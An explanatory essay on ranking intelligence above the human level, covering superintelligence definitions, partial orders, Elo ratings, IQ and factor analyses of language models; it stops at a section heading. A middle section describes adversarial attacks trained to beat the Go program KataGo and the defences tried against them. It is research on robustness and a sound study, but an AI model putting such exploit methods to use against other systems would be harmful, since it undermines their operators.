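# Whether intelligence can be ranked above the human level, and whether superintelligence can be described in advance

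## What it would mean to rank minds above the human level

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea took shape in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its present sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, maps possible routes to it. Most discussion of the subject relies on a simple picture in which minds are ranked along one line, with mice low down, people well above them, and the line continuing past the cleverest person who ever lived.

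Ranking minds above the human level, whether against people or against each other, is a separate problem from predicting what such a mind would do or depicting it. Ranking could be possible even if prediction and depiction are not. Most people can tell that a chess program is stronger than they are, because it keeps winning, but few could name its next move.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, gave the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires that machines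 can be ranked even when all of them surpass people, but it doesn't require a description of those machines. Good guessed only that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Later machines would be the work of ultraintelligent designers, Good wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which covers a mind that thinks far better than "humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good required a machine to surpass every individual at all intellectual activities. Bostrom's "virtually" lets a superintelligence do worse than people at a few odd things, and his "humans" leaves open which humans it must surpass. His 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala reproduce on the Alignment Forum,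 was stricter about which humans, requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

Bostrom also split superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom's example is a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better. Bostrom could argue for this last form only by analogy, saying that it would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees' limits are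 not fully explained by their being slower or fewer.

Bostrom's standard catalogue of minds above the human level includes fast minds, large groups of minds, and minds of higher quality. Given time, any of the three could build the other two, so their eventual reach is the same. Bostrom allowed that there may be no definite ordering of what each could do directly. A fast mind has the advantage on long chains of steps, and a large group has it on problems that divide into separate parts. He did rank quality highest, but only in a vague sense, because some problems may resist any amount of speed or manpower.

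### Orders and scales

A single scale orders minds by giving each one an overall score, so that any two can be compared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the belief in such a scale, even a rough one, the linear model of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls the underlying assumption commensurability. It explains that anyone who believes in an optimal form of intelligence must accept this assumption, because "optimal" has no meaning among things that cannot be compared.

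A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. One common way to get a partial order is through dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. For example, if several programs are run through the same tests, a program that passes every test another passes, plus one more, dominates it. Two programs that each pass a test the other fails are incomparable. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sorts AI-written programs this way, in groups of eight. In at most about 1% of the groups, test results differed but no program dominated any other. Dominance can therefore settle many comparisons, at least among attempts at one coding problem. It is much harder to say how often it would rank one whole mind above another.

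The table uses invented scores on three tasks as an illustration. The last two columns give weighted averages, the first with equal weights and the second with 80% of the weight on the third task and 10% on each of the others.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | 10/10/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 41 |
| System B | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80 | 66 |
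| System C | 70 | 95 | 70 | 78.3 | 72.5 |

B dominates both the human and A, so it ranks above them under any choice of weights. A beats the human 66.7 to 50 with equal weights, but loses 41 to 50 when most of the weight is on the third task. If the first two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the human overtakes A once the third task counts for about 64%. Whether A is smarter than the human therefore has no answer until someone picks the weights, and critics of the linear model hold that every such choice is arbitrary.

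Now suppose the row of 50s represents the best score any person has ever reached on each task. B and C then both beat every human on every task, but that doesn't settle which of them ranks higher. B leads on the first task and C on the other two, so the order depends on how the tasks are weighted. Equal weights slightly favour B, while the lopsided weights favour C. Even if we know that a system is smarter than every human, we still don't know how it ranks against other such systems.

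On a single scale, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a system that starts below people and ends above them has to pass through a level equal to theirs. Dominance gives only a partial order, so a system ranked that way can overtake people without ever being their equal. Suppose A improves on its third task alone, starting from 30. It is incomparable with the human while it scores below 50, and it dominates the human as soon as it reaches 50. There may therefore be no moment at which AI "reaches human level" across the board.

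The numbers can also mean less than they appear to, depending on the type of scale. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives standard examples. An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Its zero is arbitrary, however, so something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C. A ratio scale, such as those for length and mass, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

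Averaging the scores in the table assumes that the tests use at least interval scales. If the scales are only ordinal, one can compress the scores above 50 on the first two tasks without losing information, as long as their order stays the same. For example, changing A's 90 and 80 to 58 and 55 lowers its equal-weight average to 47.7, which is below the human's. B still dominates both A and the human, because dominance depends only on the order of scores within each task.

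Calling one mind "twice as smart" as another requires still more: a ratio scale for intelligence. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed has such a scale because durations have a true zero. The number of minds in a collective has one too, although a million times as many minds need not get a million times as much done. Nobody has a unit for quality. Good playfully valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", based on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. But that unit measures worth rather than intelligence, and Good was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

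Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, made a more sober attempt, with a separate scale for each capability. A question that a share *p* of the world's population would answer correctly has difficulty *L* = −log *p*. With base-10 logarithms, one person in a hundred can answer a level-2 question and one in a thousand a level-3 question. No test has sampled the whole world, so they had language models extrapolate from published results. To check the method, they asked the models to infer a full group's test results from those of a subgroup. This worked well on one set of verbal and number puzzles (correlations above 0.92) and less well on international school tests in mathematics and science (roughly 0.5 to 0.7).

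The levels of the existing rubric were unevenly spaced. Moving up one level made success about 32 times rarer where the difficulty lay in the volume of material, about 17 times rarer for attention, and hardly rarer at all for comprehension. Recalibration can in principle fix this, but the top of the scale poses a deeper problem. With some eight billion people alive, the rarest human success is one in eight billion, a little under level 10. If nobody can answer a question, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite number. A scale based on the share of people who succeed can therefore show that a system has surpassed every human, but not by how much.

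### Which humans, and with what tools

Researchers set the "human level" at very different points. Genewein and colleagues use the median individual as their mark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of broadly human ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, most of them from leading universities. A system that matched the median adult at everything could still fall far below the level of METR's professionals.

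At higher levels, systems are no longer compared with any one person. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. Over many tasks, this baseline describes a composite expert who may not correspond to any living person. Burnell and colleagues score a system separately on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, by the percentage of people in the sample it outperforms. One of their benchmark profiles is the 99th percentile on all ten, which presumably very few people would reach. They note that beating the sample's maximum on every faculty would be a stronger test, but it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum.

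Authors differ on whether to compare a machine with individual people or with groups. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a ladder of performance that Morris and colleagues drew up in 2023. It starts at or slightly above an unskilled human and ends with a "superhuman" system that outperforms 100% of humans. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Bostrom reserved "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above the combined intellectual capability of contemporary humanity. A machine could be smarter than every person and still lose to a large research institute, so any claim that a machine is "smarter than humans" should specify the comparison group.

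The human level also depends on which tools people are allowed. With a search engine, people can answer history questions they would fail from memory, and so can a model, but the test then no longer measures memory. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have whatever tools the AI systems are expected to use. *TasteVal* lets its experts use an AI coder but bars AI help in designing experiments and interpreting the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, has a minimum requirement that reports state how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. Price matters too. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that a machine that matches a human at any cost would have very different social effects from one that does so at a human's cost.

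The definition fails if people may use any tool, because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, they could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the imagined experts to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The date is arbitrary, but without some fixed date the human level would rise with every new tool.

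### Foreseeing a mind and understanding it

The second question, whether superintelligence can be described in advance, also contains two separate questions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, distinguishes predicting what a system will do from predicting what will result. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict each of its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they knew that its moves would lead towards a win.

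An onlooker's confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing the program's goal and how well it chooses moves, not from a rough forecast of the moves themselves. A thought experiment in the entry shows this by comparing Deep Blue with a player that picks every move at random, using the probabilities the onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The onlooker then has the same expectations about the next move for both players, but very different expectations about how the game will end. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, its opponent has probably missed something, whereas the same move by the random player is probably a blunder.

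So a ranking does let us predict some things within the field where it holds. But someone who knows only that A beats people on average can predict little about how A would do on the third task in the table, where it scores 30.

Understanding a result afterwards is separate from predicting it. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people come upon a huge, well-designed alien machine. They could not have predicted it, and they may never learn what its makers ultimately wanted. They can still recognise that the pipes are made of hard metal to keep their shape, and that the superconducting cables carry power efficiently. Conversely, a spectator can correctly bet on the stronger chess player without ever understanding why the winning move was good.

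## Chess and Go ratings, which run past the best humans

Chess and Go ratings compare players with each other, so they can continue past the best humans, unlike a scale based on the share of people who succeed. The rules determine who won, and a formula turns the results into ratings.

The formula comes from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If player A has rating *Ra* and player B has rating *Rb*, A's expected score in a game is

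*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A beginner and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, never need to meet, because a chain of players in between, each a little stronger than the last, connects them.

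The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. Elo is therefore an interval scale, and a player rated 3600 is not twice as good as one rated 1800. Ratings are also estimates, which can lag behind a player's strength. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reported in September that Modipalli Deekshitha of India had gained 297 points after two strong tournaments. Her rating had probably fallen behind her strength and then caught up. If the whole gain were real improvement, she would now score about 85% against the player she was before those tournaments.

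### The gap between people and programs

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2882, in 2014. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026, on a list computed from nearly two million games. By the formula, a gap of 910 points means that Carlsen at his peak would get about one draw in 95 games and no wins.

That prediction is less reliable than it looks. People and programs are rated in separate pools, with almost no rated games between them, so nothing fixes the distance between the two sets of ratings. The testers could add 300 points to every program's rating without contradicting any result on their list. Even one program's rating depends on the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the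 starting positions of the pieces.

Draws make the ratings even harder to interpret. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder ran a January 2026 version of Stockfish through 27,000 games against other programs. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Excluding draws, it won 87% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 330 points. A contributor to a forum thread, *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, calls this second method WILO, for wins and losses, and says one advantage is that WILO gaps don't shrink when programs have more time.

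Draws become more common as both sides make fewer mistakes, and perfect play would limit how high ratings can go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side errs. If a program drew nine of every ten games against a perfect player and lost the other, the perfect player would score 55% and be rated only 35 points higher. Two perfect players might still differ in how often they lead weaker opponents into mistakes, but neither could beat the other. Chess therefore can't measure intelligence beyond what perfect play requires.

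On the small 9×9 Go board, programs may already be close to this ceiling. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a large computer analysis by KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Most of the lines that earlier versions of the analysis judged to be draws stayed draws, and the evaluations of many inferior moves moved closer to a certain win or loss. Some evaluations still changed a lot, so the analysis is not yet a full solution.

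Go players can also measure a gap in strength by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, values that head start at about 17 points of territory. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo recovered part of the head start in both of the games he won.

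Games without a handicap would have revealed less about the size of the gap, because a player who loses every game could be slightly weaker or far weaker. Two champions played AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, without a handicap. Lee Sedol lost 1–4 in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 0–3 in 2017.

### An attack on KataGo

Elo ratings assume that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception involving the Go program KataGo. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

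Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It began with random play and practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During training it could query KataGo's network about any position, but it had no access to the weights. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, first using later versions of KataGo and then allowing KataGo more search.

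Their first attacker exploited a detail of the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had taken. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

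This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that even novices can beat it. People can also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

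No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo means odds of about 36 to 1. If KataGo beats an amateur 99 times in 100, its odds are 99 to 1. Under the Elo formula these odds multiply, so the attacker should be favoured over the amateur by more than 3,500 to 1, but the amateur actually wins.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Later networks defended well against the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. In one, the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network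 with a vision transformer, in case the original type was causing the blind spot.

The table gives results from Wang and colleagues and from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
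| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Final attacker from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. This attack weakens when KataGo searches more, but 512 visits is well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider that network superhuman. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring. People can easily defend against all of them, but a program trained against one often lost to the next.

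The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. They suspect that self-play is the underlying cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

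The top player Ke Jie still regards the weakness as open. In August 2026, he said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be idiots and playing chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. He also said this would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017. Nobody tested that at the time, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and won 65% of games at 800 visits.

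KataGo is far stronger than almost everyone who plays an ordinary game against it. But if each opponent counts as a separate task, KataGo doesn't dominate even a modest amateur, because the amateur beats an attacker that KataGo loses to. Its rating is in effect a weighted average of its results against different opponents, and the weights depend on which opponents it plays.

### Ladders and cycles

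A ranking is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and neither are the results among the attacker, KataGo and the amateur. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy combine differences in skill with cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They picture a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at that level. It is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where different styles counter each other. It narrows again near perfect play.

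They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on one half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that specifies who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows what the rules allow but very little about real players.

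To study more sensible play, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games. In most, they sampled roughly 1,000 programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They measured the cycles by finding a mixture of programs that no single program could beat on average, setting those programs aside, and repeating the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

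Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's defeats seem to conflict with this picture, since a program so far above champions should be in the narrow part of the spinning top. But the Go programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled played on a 3×3 board, and nobody had trained them to exploit one particular opponent. A perfect player can't belong to a cycle, because nobody can beat it, but a program can rarely lose to ordinary players and still be far from perfect. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

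### What the method needs

Elo ratings work in chess because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and programs can play thousands of games. General intelligence has no such rulebook, so someone has to choose the tasks and how much each one counts.

Chess ratings can extend past Carlsen's because checkmate settles who won, so nobody has to judge the quality of play. Part of what people mean by intelligence also has clear results. A computer can check a proof or run a program through tests, even when no human could have written either. But someone has to judge which legal strategy or advice to a government is better, and if the judges are human, the ranking depends on their ability to recognise work better than their own.

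Repeating a contest is less of an obstacle, at least for short tasks, because researchers can run an AI model on the same problem as often as they can afford, though they can't run a ten-year research programme 27,000 times. Many repetitions can still miss a weakness. KataGo played a vast number of games against itself without learning to protect a ring of stones, and researchers found the flaw by training an opponent to look for it.

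## IQ and the general factor, which are built from human differences

Psychologists have been choosing and weighting mental tasks for more than a century, and the best-known result is the IQ score. An IQ is a rank within a human population, converted into a number. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people and work out what share of each age group scores below each mark. The IQ for that mark is the point with the same share of area below it on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores half of their age group gets 100. Outscoring 84% gives 115, one standard deviation above the mean, and outscoring 97.7% gives 130.

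This conversion produces the bell shape, however the raw marks are spread. If everyone answered twice as many questions correctly, the average IQ would return to 100 as soon as the test makers drew a new sample. Equal steps in IQ also need not represent equal differences in intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130, which are the same size because of modelling assumptions. The first step takes a person past 34% of the population, and the second takes them past 14%.

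The table shows how rare each score is if the curve holds all the way up.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10^784 |

Among the little over eight billion people alive, the curve implies that about one has an IQ of 195 or above. The population would have to be about nine times larger for one person to be expected to reach 200. In practice, scores become unreliable well below these levels. In a sample of 2,000 people, the best performer's rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation.

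An IQ of 1,000 therefore has no defined meaning. The formula still gives odds for it, but nobody has specified what a person or machine would have to do to earn it. Two machines that answered every question correctly would get the same top mark, even if one were far more capable than the other. The scale that Romero and colleagues built from the share of people who succeed has the same limit.

Claims of childhood IQs above 200 often come from an older formula, which divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. Under that formula, a six-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would perform like a typical sixty-year-old, which would be remarkable in a child but not superhuman.

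### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. The observation has held up across many tests and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

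To extract a general factor, a researcher first puts all the tests on a common scale, so that each has the same spread. The next step is to find the set of weights that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible from person to person. That total is the first principal component, and a person's total is their score on the factor. (Other kinds of factor analysis first set aside the variation peculiar to each test, but the idea is similar.) If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

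(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

The share is 10% for ten unrelated tests. It rises to about 50%, close to what researchers find in people, when the ten tests correlate at 0.45.

Whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight. Finding such a factor therefore adds no evidence of a single underlying ability beyond the correlations themselves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested processing speed, neural efficiency or a particular brain network.

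Other theories explain the correlations between tests without a single general capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental elements and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250, and their scores correlate at about 0.5, much as people's scores do, even though the example includes no general ability. Process overlap theory is a related modern theory. Mutualism, proposed in 2006, explains the correlations through childhood development. Reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so abilities that began separately could become correlated as each strengthens the other.

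### Gould, Gardner and the replies

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that psychologists had mistaken *g*, a statistical summary, for a thing in the head and had then ranked people by it. He also pointed out that the mathematics doesn't require a general factor, because an analyst can rotate the axes and describe the same correlations with several separate abilities, none of them dominant.

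Intelligence researchers reply that these separate abilities usually correlate, so a general factor reappears one level up. In his 1993 survey of factor studies, the psychologist John Carroll arrived at such a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Krakauer reports that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. So *g* does not depend on one test or one analyst's choices. But these findings do not answer Gould's first objection, because Thomson's shared elements could also produce a stable factor that predicts outcomes.

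Howard Gardner, a developmental psychologist, argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several distinct intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner when they say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly. This is at least overstated for the skills in standard mental tests, which have average correlations near 0.5. But standard tests leave out many of the abilities Gardner lists, so part of the dispute is about what should count as intelligence.

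### From people to other kinds of mind

A general factor describes how individuals in a group differ. An ability, however important, contributes nothing to it if everyone in the group has that ability to the same degree. Nearly all sighted adults can pick out a cup on a cluttered table, so this skill hardly separates one adult from another. Yet it was very hard to build into computers.

The correlations are also established only for the group in which they were measured. Among people, quick mental arithmetic tends to go with a good vocabulary, but a pocket calculator is quick at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans too, but these studies also compared members of one species with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that IQ puzzles track a wider ability in one species at best. Language models already score above the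 human average on such tests, but that result alone can't show that they have the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in a person.

This doesn't rule out a general factor among machines. It means that researchers have to look for one in data about machines.

### Factor analyses of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, treated 29 language models as the people and 27 tasks as the mental tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted best and together explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, predicting text, and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, although a second method gave a similar grouping. The three factors also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

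Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Six of them had more than 500 questions each, so chance affected those scores less. Among the six shorter tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Because models may have learned the relevant material in training, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

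More recent work uses harder tests. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In Epoch AI's late-2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variation in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, combines strength at operating software with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

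*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five benchmarks in the main analysis. The first component explained 90% of the variation.

These percentages are hard to compare. With only five tests, the first component would explain 20% even if the tests had nothing in common, and using similar tests raises the figure further. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between finding one factor and finding three partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

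### Why models might share a factor

Model size is one likely cause, because a larger network can learn more patterns of every kind. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general factor scores and the number of adjustable values in a model, with most of the gain occurring among smaller models. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, size correlated with all three factors, at 0.49 to 0.70. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction, so not every change moves all abilities in the same direction.

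Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If a collection contains plenty of history, law and medicine, a model that learns more of it will improve on all three, even if the subjects require no common skill. Developers also work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks, which adds to the tendency of scores to rise together.

Time has a similar effect, because models from 2019 do worse than models from 2025 on almost everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the factor therefore remains among models of similar age. This correction doesn't remove the effects of size or shared data, however.

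Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 77% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among a later group of only four models, tested on four benchmarks. With groups this small, the drop is weak evidence that the factor is weakening.

Krakauer's argument that models gain one ability at the expense of another is also weaker than it looks. He bases it on the fact that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative after he removes the general factor. But the factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. Such remainders must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24. It is more informative that hard mathematics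 still groups with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic with coding.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

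The difference matters for superintelligence. In a deep world, a system far above people in mathematics and coding would probably be far above them in most other things, while in a contingent world it could remain ordinary at whatever its developers had neglected. We can't tell from the samples which world we are in, partly because they contain only language models. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, would not have fitted the pattern.

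A factor found among models also does not place people on the same scale. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for both people and models. In one, players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. Across the three tests, only two of ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, resembled people in which versions were hard for them. Eleven people is a small sample, but the result suggests that a test that is hard for models may be easy for people, or the reverse.

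### Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

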